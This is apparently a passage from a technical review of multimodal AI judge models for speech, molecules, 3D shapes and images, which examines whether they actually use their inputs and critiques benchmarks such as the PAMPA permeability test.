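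*SpeechQualityLLM* (Monjur and Nirjon, 2025) turned NISQA's ratings into questions and answers about overall quality, noisiness, coloration, discontinuity and loudness. A model trained on them can answer questions about a clip in words as well as numbers. QualiSpeech, an earlier project that *CoTTAGE* (2026) describes, also collected people's written reasons for their ratings. These reasons are the closest audio equivalent of Flex-Omni-7B's training explanations, but people wrote them after listening to the speech.

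Other groups prompt existing audio models without training them as judges. Chiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles*, asked GPT-4o-audio and Gemini 2.5 Pro to assess emotion, volume, pace, emphasis, pitch and non-verbal sounds in generated speech. Gemini agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. So a strong general model can be a useful judge of speaking style without special training, although its developer may have already trained it with audio labels.

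Agreement of this kind doesn't show that the judge uses the sound of the voice, since the words can also convey a style. The prompt in *AudioJudge* (2025) warns judges about a flat voice saying "I am speaking excitedly", which should rank below a voice that sounds excited.

Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, generated two recordings of the same sentence in different emotional tones, such as anger and sadness, and wrote a suitable reply to each. The judge heard one recording and chose between the replies. A judge that relied only on the words would choose the same reply for both recordings and get one wrong.

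They also tested whether the judge could name the emotion, and whether it could choose the right reply when told the emotion in writing. Some judges passed both tests on an item but still chose the wrong reply after hearing the recording. Others did well at matching both recordings to the replies, but much worse in the ordinary format with one recording. A judge can evidently have the skills it needs but fail to combine them.

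People also found the single-sentence version hard. Seven students who had no part in the research chose correctly between 54% and 72% of the time, so some of the models' errors may come from unclear emotion in the synthetic voices. On longer conversations, where the right reply depended on when the speaker became frustrated, people scored between 87.5% and 93.9%. Judges did especially badly on these conversations in the ordinary format, and unclear recordings are much less likely to explain those errors.

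A judge can also rely on the wrong feature of the sound. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) varied loudness, richness of content and emotional delivery in recordings given to six speech judges. The judges consistently favoured louder audio and preferred content-rich speech more strongly than human listeners did. Their explanations rarely mentioned the feature that had changed the verdict and repeatedly used the same small vocabulary. Flex-Omni-7B learned to write explanations from text alone, so a fluent explanation from it is weak evidence that it detected the fault it describes in the audio.

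Some systems use other programs to describe the sound in words for a text-only judge. *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (2026) points out that such a judge may just copy a label supplied by one of those programs. It proposes testing for this by supplying a wrong label alongside the audio, which a judge that uses the audio should ignore.

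## Do they work on molecules and 3D shapes?

Ko and colleagues built a judge for molecules, Flex-Mol-LLaMA. They also tried to build one for 3D shapes, but it never got past training. The molecule judge raised another model's accuracy on a chemistry test by 5 to 13 points. However, a program that gave the same answer for every molecule would have scored higher than any of their results.

### How a molecule reaches a language model

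Chemists can write a molecule as a line of text in a notation called SMILES. Letters stand for atoms and matching digits show where a ring closes, so benzene, a ring of six carbon atoms, is C1=CC=CC=C1. Language models often misread these strings because they split them into fragments that don't match chemical groups. *Mol-LLaMA* (Kim, Lee and Hwang, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o mistook the anxiety drug bromazepam for a quinazoline, which has a different ring structure.

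The Mol-LLaMA model uses two encoders. One represents the molecule as a 2D graph of atoms and bonds, and the other as a set of atoms at positions in 3D space. A blending module adds information from each encoder's vectors to the other's. A component called a Q-Former then condenses the result into eight vectors that the language model can process alongside text.

Kim and colleagues asked several versions of the model to describe diphenyl ether, which consists of two benzene rings joined by an oxygen atom. With only the 2D encoder, the model described a phosphorus compound. With only the 3D encoder, it left out the oxygen. With both encoders but no blending module, it added a third ring and a second oxygen. The full model got the structure right.

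Mol-LLaMA's researchers first trained the blending module and the Q-Former to match molecules with their systematic chemical names. They then trained both parts, plus small additions to the language model, on 284,000 descriptions, explanations and conversations about molecules. GPT-4o wrote this material from the molecules' names and database entries and scored its factual accuracy, and the researchers kept only what it rated fully correct. An AI judge had therefore helped select Mol-LLaMA's training data before Ko and colleagues began.

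### Turning Mol-LLaMA into a judge

Mol-LLaMA's backbone is Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta. Kim and colleagues left its weights unchanged and trained LoRA adapters, which add a small correction to them. If W is one of the original weight matrices, the model computes with

W + BA,

where B and A are the adapter's two narrow matrices.

Ko and colleagues fine-tuned the backbone without the adapters, on the same thousand text explanations they used for their other judges, which changed W to W + Δ. They then put the adapters back, along with the encoders and the Q-Former, so the judge uses W + Δ + BA. They did not train the molecular parts any further.

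This procedure depends on Δ being small, because the adapters had learned to work with W. Δ is plausibly small after only about 500 small updates. The researchers tested whether Flex-VL-7B could still answer ordinary questions about images, but they report no similar check for molecules.

There is also some reason to expect more damage here than in the image and audio judges. JudgeLRM-7B, which wrote the explanations, shares its backbone with the Qwen models. Ko and colleagues suggest that this similarity helps prevent forgetting, because the explanations are already close to what the Qwen models would write. Llama 3.1 belongs to a different family, so it doesn't have that advantage.

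### The membrane test

The only property they tested is how easily a molecule passes through an artificial membrane. The laboratory test for this is PAMPA (parallel artificial membrane permeability assay), and the public collection Therapeutics Data Commons (TDC) provides results for about 2,000 compounds. TDC's *ADME Property Prediction Task Overview* describes PAMPA as a cheap alternative to tests on cells. PAMPA doesn't model the proteins that carry some drugs into or out of cells, but it is still useful because most drugs enter the body by diffusing through membranes.

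The model has to classify each molecule's permeability as "high" or "low-to-moderate". Permeability isn't directly visible in a molecule's structure, so the model has to recognise the chemical groups and work out what they imply, such as that small, uncharged molecules tend to pass through more easily. The task therefore tests reasoning as well as perception, which should suit a judge trained on written reasoning.

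Kim and colleagues used three prompts. They asked only for the answer in the default prompt, asked for reasons as well in the second, and listed eight relevant properties, such as size, charge and polarity, in the third.

Ko and colleagues used the judge, Flex-Mol-LLaMA, in two ways. For best-of-N, Mol-LLaMA wrote 16 answers about each molecule, with explanations, and the judge chose among them. For preference training, the judge chose between pairs of Mol-LLaMA's answers to other questions. The researchers trained Mol-LLaMA further on those choices and then tested it without the judge.

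| Accuracy on PAMPA in % | Default prompt | Asked for reasons | Given the list of properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mol-LLaMA alone | 63.6 | 64.4 | 72.5 |
| Best of 16, chosen by the judge | 68.9 | 69.8 | 77.5 |
| After preference training | 76.4 | 75.9 | 80.1 |
| Same answer for every molecule | 84.5 | 84.5 | 84.5 |

The first three rows measure the judge indirectly, by whether it helps another model answer correctly, because no set of chemists' preferences was available to compare its verdicts with. On that measure, they look like steady progress.

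### Why a constant answer wins

The last row of the table comes from Kim and colleagues' own results. With the third prompt, the older model Llama 2 gave every molecule the same label and scored 84.52%. *DrugAgent* (2024) lists 407 molecules in the test set when TDC's data are split at random. A score of 84.52% on 407 molecules means that 344 were labelled correctly, so the rarer label applies to only 63. The size of the test set depends slightly on the split, and *TxGemma* (2025), which separates molecules by their core structure, has 408.

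With such uneven classes, a model can raise its accuracy simply by giving the common label more often. If its answers have no relation to the molecules, its expected accuracy is

84.5 − 0.69 × (percentage of answers with the rarer label).

Kim and colleagues report this percentage for each model to show which ones lean towards one label. We can therefore use it to work out how much of Mol-LLaMA's accuracy would be explained by guessing.

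| Mol-LLaMA alone, in % | Default prompt | Asked for reasons | Given the list of properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with the rarer label | 36.9 | 31.9 | 17.4 |
| Accuracy expected from guessing at that rate | 59.1 | 62.5 | 72.5 |
| Actual accuracy | 63.6 | 64.4 | 72.5 |

When given the list of properties, Mol-LLaMA did no better than guessing. The figures imply that it gave the rarer label to 11 of the 63 molecules that had it and to 60 of the other 344, or 17% of each group. The list raised its accuracy by nine points over the default prompt, but only because the model chose the common label more often. With the default prompt, it was slightly better than guessing at telling the two groups apart.

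Another experiment by Kim and colleagues shows that accuracy on this test has little to do with chemistry. They trained one version of Mol-LLaMA only on conversations, and GPT-4o rated its descriptions of chemical and biological features about half as highly as those of the full model. Yet this version scored 83.1% on PAMPA with the list of properties, higher than any result involving the judge, and 41.0% with the default prompt.

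Ko and colleagues say their score of 80.1% beats the previous state of the art, but they compare it only with models built on Llama 3 or 3.1. An earlier version of Mol-LLaMA built on Llama 2 scored 79.6% when asked for reasons, compared with 75.9% for Ko and colleagues' model after preference training. LLaMo, another molecular model built on Llama 2, scored 84.3% with the default prompt by giving the rarer label to only three molecules.

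None of this proves that the judge failed. Its gains could come from better recognition of both groups, but accuracy alone can't show that. If preference training had only reduced Mol-LLaMA's use of the rarer label from 37% to 12%, guessing at that rate would have produced about 76% accuracy with the default prompt, which is what the trained model scored.

AUROC is a more informative measure, and scikit-fingerprints' *load_pampa_ncats*, a documentation page for a chemistry software library, recommends it for this dataset. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen molecule with high permeability gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Giving every molecule the same answer yields an AUROC of 0.5. Reporting accuracy separately for the 63 and the 344 molecules would also settle most of the question.

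### What the judge adds to best-of-16

Ko and colleagues found that accuracy rose as the judge chose from more answers. Picking at random from more answers wouldn't raise accuracy on average, so the judge's scores must carry some information, either about the molecules or about which label is common.

They also found that answers with higher scores were more often correct, and concluded that the judge captures meaningful signals from the molecules. But because the classes are uneven, a judge that just tended to score the common label higher would produce the same pattern. With the default prompt, Mol-LLaMA was right about 88% of the time when it gave the common label and about 21% of the time when it gave the rarer one.

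Majority voting would be a useful comparison because it also uses 16 answers but needs no judge. A model that ignored the molecule and gave the common label 63% of the time would be right about 59% of the time with a single answer. Taking the majority of 16 answers, with ties broken at random, would give the common label for about 85% of the molecules and be right about 74% of the time, which is higher than the judge's 68.9%. Mol-LLaMA's answers presumably do vary with the molecule, so voting might help it less, but Ko and colleagues don't report the comparison.

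They also do not report a blank-input control, in which the judge would score the same answers without the molecule. Each answer contains an explanation, so the judge could give higher scores to answers with more coherent explanations without using the molecule.

The gains are also modest for a test of this size. Choosing from 16 answers added 5.0 to 5.5 points, while an accuracy of around 65% on 407 molecules has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The researchers averaged ten runs because several answers often tied for the highest score. Averaging reduces noise from sampling and tie-breaking, but not the uncertainty from having only 63 molecules with the rarer label.

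### Preference training and the temperature rule

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate scoring model. For a question x with preferred answer y₁ and rejected answer y₂, it lowers

−log σ(β [log(p(y₁|x) / p₀(y₁|x)) − log(p(y₂|x) / p₀(y₂|x))]).

Here p is the probability that the model currently gives an answer, p₀ is the probability before this training, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. This is the Bradley–Terry loss again, but an answer's score is now how much more probable training has made it.

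Ko and colleagues took questions about molecular structure and about chemical and biological features from Mol-LLaMA's training data. For each question, Mol-LLaMA wrote one answer at a temperature of 0.8 and another at 1.2. A higher temperature makes unlikely words more common, so over a few hundred words the second answer will usually contain more of them. For example, if one word is four times as probable as the only alternative at a temperature of 1, the model picks it 85% of the time at 0.8 and 76% of the time at 1.2.

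The judge compared the two answers in both orders. The researchers kept a pair only if the low-temperature answer won both times, which left 4,253 pairs. Checking both orders is a sensible protection against position bias. Requiring the low-temperature answer to win probably also removes some mistaken verdicts, since high-temperature answers are more likely to contain errors.

But this rule also makes the low-temperature answer the preferred one in every pair, so the judge only decided which pairs to keep. A model trained on these pairs can learn to choose its most probable words more often, as it does at low temperature. If its most probable answer was usually the common label, this alone would raise its accuracy on PAMPA.

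A simple control would be to train another copy of Mol-LLaMA on 4,253 randomly chosen pairs, always preferring the low-temperature answer. If the judge-selected pairs led to larger gains than these, the difference would be due to the judge. The reported gains of 8 to 13 points are too large to be noise, but without this comparison they can't be attributed to the judge.

### Fluent explanations of the wrong molecule

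Two of the judge's published explanations raise doubts about how well it assesses answers. In the first, Mol-LLaMA had wrongly said that a molecule's permeability was low to moderate. The judge considered the molecule's size, rigidity and other properties, concluded that its permeability was probably "moderate", and scored the answer 6.5. That score was appropriately low, since the judge's scores normally ranged from 6.0 to 9.5, but the explanation agrees with the wrong answer. It reads more like an attempt at the permeability question than an assessment of Mol-LLaMA's answer, and the 6.5 may even be a rating of the molecule's permeability.

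The second example is a pair of answers about a molecule's biological effects. The molecule's systematic name describes two linked amino-acid units with a naphthalene group, a pair of fused rings, at one end. The first answer called it N-acetylfentanyl, an opioid, and described its supposed painkilling effects. The second was also inaccurate but much closer, calling it a derivative of the amino acid lysine with two naphthalene groups. The judge gave the first answer 9 and the second 4. It treated the molecule as an opioid and criticised the second answer for mentioning amino acids and naphthalene groups, because opioids don't usually contain them.

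Ko and colleagues use this example to illustrate how they collected preferences for training. It is only one pair, but it shows a judge reasoning soundly from a false premise that it took from one of the answers. The judge may be particularly prone to such errors because it has the same encoders, Q-Former and adapters as Mol-LLaMA. If those parts misrepresent a molecule, the answering model and the judge are likely to make the same mistake.

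A text-only judge could have caught this error if it had the molecule's systematic name, which specifies the atoms and how they are connected. Words can't describe a photograph that completely. Kim and colleagues used a text-only judge in their own evaluation, giving GPT-4o each molecule's name and a database description and having it score the answers. Ko and colleagues consider GPT-4o unreliable for this because it can't process molecular structures directly. Their concern is reasonable when GPT-4o has to work from SMILES strings, as the bromazepam example shows, but less convincing when it has a systematic name and a description written by experts. Comparing GPT-4o, given this information, with Flex-Mol-LLaMA on answers that chemists had marked would show whether Flex-Mol-LLaMA gains anything from its encoders.

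### The failed judge for 3D shapes

Ko and colleagues also tried their recipe on 3D-LLM, a model that takes point clouds, which represent an object or a room as a set of points in space. They couldn't train a working judge and report no scores. They blame the model's backbone, Flan-T5-XL, which can process only 512 tokens at a time and had little training in reasoning.

The context window alone would have ruled out half of the training data, because the explanations that compare two answers all exceed 750 tokens. Those about a single answer exceed 375 tokens, which leaves at most about 135 for the instructions, question and answer. Shorter explanations might have fitted, but the researchers had found that long ones trained better judges. A backbone with weak reasoning also might not have learned much from long or short ones.

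They reply that every judge built on a language model inherits the limits of its backbone. They claim to show how little text is needed to turn an existing multimodal model into a judge, not to improve the underlying model. This is fair, but a weak backbone is a bigger obstacle for their method than for some others. A judge trained on labelled shapes can output a bare score without writing or reading a long explanation, but a text-trained judge depends on the backbone's ability to reason in words, because its training adds nothing else.

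The failure doesn't show that reasoning learned from text can't transfer to 3D shapes, because the backbone never learned the reasoning. Testing whether it can transfer would require a 3D model with a backbone about as capable as those of the image and audio judges.

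## Do they examine the input or only read the answers?

Text-trained judges do examine the input, but they often fail to use what they detect in it when judging answers. Park and colleagues gave Flex-VL-7B pairs of answers about an image, one correct and one with a single visual detail changed. It failed to prefer the correct answer in 23.5% of pairs, though in most of those cases it could answer the question correctly when asked directly. Its base model failed in 30.5% of pairs, so training on text reduced these failures but left most of them.

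### One wrong detail in a fluent answer

Park and colleagues took the questions from MLLM-as-a-Judge and changed only a detail such as a colour, a count or a position, leaving the reasoning fluent. They then sorted the judge's failures by whether it could answer the question about the image when asked directly.

| Share of pairs in % | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base model) | Flex-VL-7B | Flex-VL-7B after training on altered answers |
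|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the correct answer | 69.5 | 76.6 | 85.7 |
| Fails, and gets the direct question wrong | 14.0 | 9.4 | 6.7 |
| Fails, but gets the direct question right | 16.4 | 14.1 | 7.6 |
| All failures | 30.5 | 23.5 | 14.3 |

When the judge gets the direct question wrong, it has probably misperceived the image. When it gets the question right but still fails to prefer the correct answer, Park and colleagues call this failure response anchoring, because the judge bases its verdict on the answer's description of the image instead of its own reading. Response anchoring accounts for 60% of Flex-VL-7B's failures.

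Text training reduced failures from misperception by a third but failures from anchoring by only a seventh, which is surprising because the training didn't change the vision encoder. Flex-VL-7B may have become better at answering the direct questions, as it did on one of the two question-answering tests that Ko and colleagues ran. A pair it still judged wrongly would then count as an anchoring failure instead of a misperception failure. Text training may therefore have reduced anchoring more than the figures suggest, though many anchoring failures remain.

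Some of Flex-VL-7B's 7-point improvement may not come from examining the image. Park and colleagues count equal scores as a failure because the judge has not penalised the wrong answer. Text-trained judges rarely give equal scores, so Flex-VL-7B could have gained by separating answers that its base model scored the same. Comparing how often each model gives equal scores would show whether it did.

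The direct question is also an imperfect test of perception, because a model can guess the right answer or reach it without noticing the detail that the researchers changed. Some of the 14.1% may therefore be misperception.

The untreated judges picked the correct answer more than 80% of the time when the altered answer contained faulty reasoning as well as a wrong visual detail. Their accuracy was over 10 percentage points lower when only the visual detail was wrong.

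### Reading the image correctly and passing the wrong answer

One of Park and colleagues' published examples illustrates anchoring. The image is a small table of Nobel Prize winners, and the question is how many more Canada had than Italy in the 1990s. The table lists 8 for Canada and 1 for Italy. The answer being judged uses 7 and 3 instead, and gives the difference as 4.

Flex-VL-7B's explanation gives the right figures from the table and the right difference, 7, but then quotes the wrong answer in full and calls it accurate. The model scored the answer 5 out of 5, while people gave it 1. To reject the answer, it only had to compare the two sets of numbers, and it did not. The thousand explanations it learned from were all text, so none could have shown that step with an image.

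In another example, the judge's criteria led it to underrate an answer. The question was how many miles per gallon an average city bus gets, and the image was an ordinary street scene. The answer said the picture didn't contain this information, and people gave it 4 out of 5. Flex-VL-7B also judged that the information was missing but scored the answer 2, partly because the reply wasn't direct enough.

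Judges without this text training make the same kind of mistake. Zou and colleagues asked Phi-4-Multimodal, a small general-purpose model, to choose between two descriptions of a cat lying on a black laptop. It preferred the one that called the laptop silver because it added a detail, the contrast with the cat's fur. When the researchers had the model write its own description first and use that as a reference, it wrote that the laptop was black and changed its verdict. This method needs no training, but it can't help when the judge also misreads the image while writing its own description.

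Anchoring may come from a more general tendency of multimodal models to follow text over images. In *Beyond Modality Preference*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave four models images paired with contradictory text. A Qwen2.5 model answered 84.4% of questions correctly from the image alone. With the contradictory text added, it gave the answer supported by the image only 32.7% of the time and the answer supported by the text 55.3% of the time. The other three models also shifted heavily towards the text.

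The shift was stronger when the image was harder to read. With heavy blurring, a Qwen3 model could still answer 65.1% of questions from the image alone, but when contradictory text was present, it followed the image only 3.2% of the time. If judges behave the same way, text will mislead them most easily about details that are hard to make out. The comparison isn't exact, because a judge's task is to assess text that may be wrong, whereas these models were only answering questions.

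Pan and colleagues also traced the habit to a small set of attention heads, the components that determine how much each token draws on the others. They could make a model's answers rely more on the image, without retraining the model, by raising these heads' attention to the image and lowering their attention to the text. They did this for question answering, and it would be worth trying on a judge.

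### Changing the image instead of the answer

In *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) started with a written solution that contained one false statement about an image. They then edited the image to make the statement true, for example by changing the height of a bar in a chart. A judge that uses the image should now rate the same solution higher.

Some judges change their verdicts whenever an image changes at all, so the researchers also saved each image again without altering its content. Their grounding score is

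share of verdicts that change after the edit − share that change after re-saving.

A judge that ignores images scores 0, and one that follows every edit scores 1. Another measure, detection, is how often the judge, given the original image, scores a correct solution above one with a false statement about the image. This is close to what Park and colleagues measured.

| Average over four datasets | Grounding score | Detection |
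|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | −0.01 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| VisualPRM-8B (trained to check reasoning steps) | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.70 | 0.87 |

Flex-VL-7B wasn't among the nine judges in the study, but its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was. The base model's detection rate of 63% is fairly close to the 69.5% that Park and colleagues found with different images and prompts. Both groups found it above chance but far from reliable.

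The main argument of the paper is that a low grounding score doesn't prove that a judge ignores the image. The judge may have read the original correctly but failed to register the edit. Under the researchers' assumptions, detection equals the share of details that the judge reads correctly in the original image, and the following formula gives how far that share drops after the edit:

(detection − grounding score) − share of verdicts that change after re-saving.

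This figure is 0.13 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the two lowest among the nine judges. On the two larger datasets, the typical judge acted on only 54% of the edits to details it could otherwise read.

In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision detected the false statement in all 22 science questions when the image was unedited, but never changed its verdict after an edit. Khanbayov and Kurban found that its scores did change, but not enough to switch a verdict between favourable and unfavourable. An auditor who saw only the grounding score would have wrongly concluded that this judge did not use the images.

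The formula assumes that the image affects the verdict only through whether the judge's reading of one detail matches the solution's claim. This simplification doesn't fit a judge that weighs several clues at once. The detection results don't depend on this assumption, and they are also closer to actual use, since judges normally receive unedited images.

In the same study, the four commercial judges changed 77% of their verdicts when the image was blank but only 57% when it was replaced by an unrelated one. So when a blank-input control changes many verdicts, the judge may be reacting to the missing image rather than having relied on what the image showed.

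### Training a judge to notice the detail

Park and colleagues then used altered answers to train a judge, starting from Flex-VL-7B. They took about 3,000 questions with correct answers from a public set of image preferences and altered each answer in the same two ways, with and without faulty reasoning. The judge had to score the correct answer and both altered ones.

The correct answer should come first, the one with only a false detail second, and the one with both faults last. Three answers form three pairs, and the reward is the share of pairs that the judge puts in the right order:

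| Pairs in the right order | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The researchers trained the judge with GRPO, the method used in *Omni-R1*, and gave it five attempts at each example. An output in the wrong format received no reward.

A judge that relies on the quality of the reasoning can rank the answer with both faults last, but it can't reliably tell the other two apart. To earn the full reward consistently, it has to check the visual detail. This training cut the failure rate from 23.5% to 14.3%. Failures from anchoring fell by almost half and failures from misperception by less than a third, as would be expected if the judge's use of its perception improved more than the perception itself.

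This result calls for caution for two reasons. Park and colleagues built the test pairs much like the training examples, so the judge may have learned to recognise how altered answers are worded. Testing the judge without images would show how much of the gain remains. The remedy also uses supervision on images, so the 14.3% does not come from text training alone, even though no person had to compare the altered answers.

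Agreement with people improved much less. On the human-labelled pairs in MLLM-as-a-Judge, excluding ties, accuracy rose from 62.3%, Park and colleagues' own measurement of Flex-VL-7B, to 64.5%. A judge can evidently become much better at catching false visual details without a comparable gain on this benchmark, probably because few of its pairs depend on one such detail. So pairwise accuracy there is a poor guide to whether a judge checks the image.

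Park and colleagues also compared types of training data, using 10,000 examples each time. Ordinary image preferences, without deliberate alterations, raised accuracy on the same pairs to 64.1%. Altered answers raised it to 64.4%, and to 64.8% with the ranking reward. So most of the improvement on this benchmark came from training on image preferences of any kind. The paper doesn't break down the failure rate on altered details by type of training data, so ordinary preferences might have reduced anchoring too.

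Some faults remained after the training. One question asked at what angle a man was holding a plate, and the answer being judged gave 90 degrees. People scored it 1 out of 5. Both Flex-VL-7B and the retrained judge scored it 5 and argued that 90 degrees was right, largely by repeating the answer's argument. Park and colleagues attribute such cases to the model's weak grasp of three-dimensional space, which training on verdicts is unlikely to fix.

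### Adding a text judge's weights to an image model

Li and colleagues provide stronger evidence that preferences learned from text can work together with vision. They combined Llama-3.2-Vision, which accepts images, with Tulu-2.5-RM, a judge that was trained on text preferences and outputs only a score for each answer. Both models derive from the same language model, Llama 3.1 8B.

Each model's task vector records how its training changed the weights they have in common. If θ_base stands for the original weights, then

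τ_image = θ_image − θ_base

τ_judge = θ_judge − θ_base

θ_merged = θ_base + λ(τ_image + τ_judge).

The number λ controls how much of both changes to add. With λ = 1 the merged model gets both in full, and with λ = 0.5 its weights are the average of the two models' weights. The paper omits θ_base from the last line, but the standard method adds the changes to the original weights. The merged judge's final layer, which produces the score, comes from the text judge.

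Adding the two changes works well only if they don't interfere much with each other. One variant, DARE, reduces interference by setting a random share of each task vector to zero and enlarging the rest to compensate. DARE combined with the formula above gave the best result on VL-RewardBench.

The researchers tested this merged judge with and without images. On VL-RewardBench, it chose between two answers. On the other tests, Llama-3.2-Vision wrote eight answers to each question and the judge picked one. TextVQA asks about writing in pictures, and MMMU-Pro contains university-level exam questions.

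| Accuracy in % | Merged judge with images | Merged judge without images | Text judge alone | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 59.7 | 44.5 | 38.9 | 50.0 |
| TextVQA | 58.8 | 36.2 | 42.6 | 48.2 |
| MMMU-Pro, standard version | 30.3 | 32.1 | 29.8 | 29.2 |
| MMMU-Pro, vision version | 22.4 | 20.8 | 21.4 | 18.4 |

The judge uses the images on the first two tests, since removing them lowers its score by 15 points on VL-RewardBench and 23 on TextVQA. Without images, it does worse than random choice on both, so the preferences it learned from text favour the wrong answer more often than not on these questions. The images more than offset this bias.

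Removing the images from the standard version of MMMU-Pro does not lower the judge's score. Li and colleagues suggest that the questions emphasise reasoning, so the judge learns more from whether an answer is coherent than from the picture. Another, simpler explanation consistent with the scores is that the judge gains almost nothing from the images, so removing them can hardly lower its score. With images, it scores only 1.1 points above the 29.2% expected from picking answers at random. All five merging methods in the paper scored slightly higher without the images, which may mean that the images were a mild distraction.

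The vision version puts the question inside the picture. Without the picture, the judge has only the eight answers and not the question, yet it still scores 2.4 points above random choice, apparently because good answers to these questions have a recognisable style.

Merging requires no further training, but it requires some image preferences for choosing the settings. Li and colleagues chose λ and the other settings using 400 examples from RLAIF-V, a set of image preferences that also supplied some of VL-RewardBench's questions. The best settings varied between tests, so a developer without suitable examples might choose badly.

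These results don't directly apply to Flex-VL-7B, because the merged judge has a different backbone, learned from far more text preferences and writes no explanation. It also scores 11 points higher than Flex-VL-7B on VL-RewardBench. Still, it shows that a judge can learn its preferences from text and depend heavily on the image. It is less clear how much merging improved the use of images, because calculating that also requires Llama-3.2-Vision's own score without images.

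### Judges trained on images learn to ignore them too

In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li and colleagues (a different group) found that even models trained on labelled images often learn to judge answers without looking at the images.

One study trained each judge on one of three sets of image preferences (VLFeedback, POVID or RLHF-V), starting from the 8-billion-parameter model InternVL2. The judges were right 91.4% of the time on average when tested on new pairs from the same set. Removing the images at test time lowered this by only 2.8 points. Judges that had no images in training or testing scored just 1.2 points lower than those that always had them.

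The textual clues that made this possible worked less well on other datasets. When the researchers tested each judge on the other two sets, average accuracy fell to 68.1%. The judge trained on POVID scored 100% on its own test pairs but as low as 47.8% on another set. Answer length explains only part of the judges' success without images, because they still did very well when the better answer was, on average, no longer than the worse one.

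The researchers then split the unfamiliar pairs by whether a text-only judge got them right. The judge that received images was, on average, 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs that the text-only judge got wrong. Some gap would appear even if the judges used different clues, because ambiguous or mislabelled pairs are harder for both, but a gap this large suggests that they rely on many of the same clues.

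The shortcuts also made results worse when a judge chose between answers. InternVL2 wrote 64 answers to each question, and a judge picked the best. With the judge trained on RLHF-V, the score on a general test of image questions was 39.9, down from 43.4 without a judge.

Their remedy trains a text-only copy alongside the main judge. It multiplies the main judge's loss on each pair by

L_text / (L_text + L_image),

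where L_text is the text-only copy's loss on that pair and L_image is the main judge's. If the text-only copy finds a pair easy, L_text is small and the pair counts for little. If only the judge with the image can get it right, the pair counts for almost its full weight. This raised accuracy on unfamiliar sets from 68.1% to 78.5%, at a cost of 1.2 points on familiar ones. With the RLHF-V judge, the score for chosen answers rose from 39.9 to 44.5, slightly better than not choosing.

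A text-trained judge has an advantage here because it never trains on an image dataset, so it can't learn clues peculiar to one, such as the needless descriptions that identify POVID's bad answers. It can still have general biases from its text training, such as favouring detailed answers.

Ko and colleagues compared text with images as training material, and took the image examples from RLHF-V. A judge can reach 85.5% on that set without images, compared with 87.0% with them, so a model trained on it gains little accuracy from using the images. Training on image examples that can't be solved from the text might have produced a stronger judge to compare with the text-trained one.

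### Telling perceptual errors from logical ones

Two benchmarks from 2026 label perceptual and logical errors separately. M-JudgeBench, from *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, contains 738 pairs of solutions that all reach the right final answer. One solution in each pair is free of errors, so guessing would score 50%. The other contains a misreading of the image, a logical error or a minor slip such as a copying error.

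| Accuracy in % | Misread image | Faulty logic | Minor slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.8 | 58.4 | 41.3 |
| UnifiedReward (trained on image preferences) | 83.5 | 87.4 | 77.4 |
| R1-Reward (trained on image preferences) | 79.8 | 79.0 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 90.3 | 95.4 | 76.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2 | 97.5 | 92.5 |

Flex-VL-7B's base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, barely beats guessing on either perceptual or logical errors. UnifiedReward, which the paper lists as built on the same base model, scores about 29 points higher on both. Training may not account for the whole difference, because the two models had different prompts and Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to answer without reasoning first. The results don't include Flex-VL-7B. Testing it would show whether training on text explanations improves the detection of logical errors more than perceptual ones.

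Perceptual errors are only slightly harder to find than logical ones here, which seems to conflict with Park and colleagues' results. The likely reason is that the final answer here stays correct. If a solution misreads a diagram but still reaches the right answer, the misreading will often contradict a later step, so a judge can find an error labelled perceptual without looking at the diagram. In Park and colleagues' pairs, the false detail leads to a wrong answer without contradicting the later steps.

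Another part of M-JudgeBench suggests that judges are also influenced by which model seems to have written a solution. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct picked the correct one of two short solutions 80.8% of the time when different models had written them, but only 57.7% when the same model had written both. If one model is usually right, a judge can often pick the correct solution by its style alone. That doesn't work when both solutions come from the same model, so these pairs are a stricter test of whether the judge checks the content.

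In *MMErroR*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked models to identify the type of error in a reasoning chain instead of choosing between solutions. GPT-5 inserted a single error into each chain, and 20 specialists checked the results over three rounds. The final set has 1,997 chains. In 636 of them, the error is a misreading of the image, and in the rest it is faulty logic, wrong background knowledge or a misunderstood question.

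Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the 12 models, named the right type of error 66.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the weaker group of human experts and 89.5% for the stronger. Random guessing scores about 23%. When Shi and colleagues didn't tell the model that an error was present, its score fell to 61.4%. Every chain contains an error, so the benchmark can't measure how often a model reports an error in a sound chain.

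Models were also better at answering the original question when they had diagnosed the error correctly. This suggests that many missed errors come from not understanding the problem or the picture, though judges sometimes understand both and still accept a wrong answer. Reasoning at length seems to help with diagnosis. The version of Qwen3-VL-32B that reasons before answering scored 59.3%, compared with 43.0% for the version that answers directly.

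## Why might reasoning learned from text carry over, and does perception suffer?

Reasoning learned from text could carry over to images and sound because the same backbone processes all three. Experiments on problem solving partly support this. After enough text training, models reason better about pictures and videos, but their perception gets slightly worse. The largest gains, however, needed reinforcement learning. Flex-VL-7B and Flex-Omni-7B learned by imitating written explanations, and reasoning learned that way carries over less reliably.

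### How a skill could move from words to images

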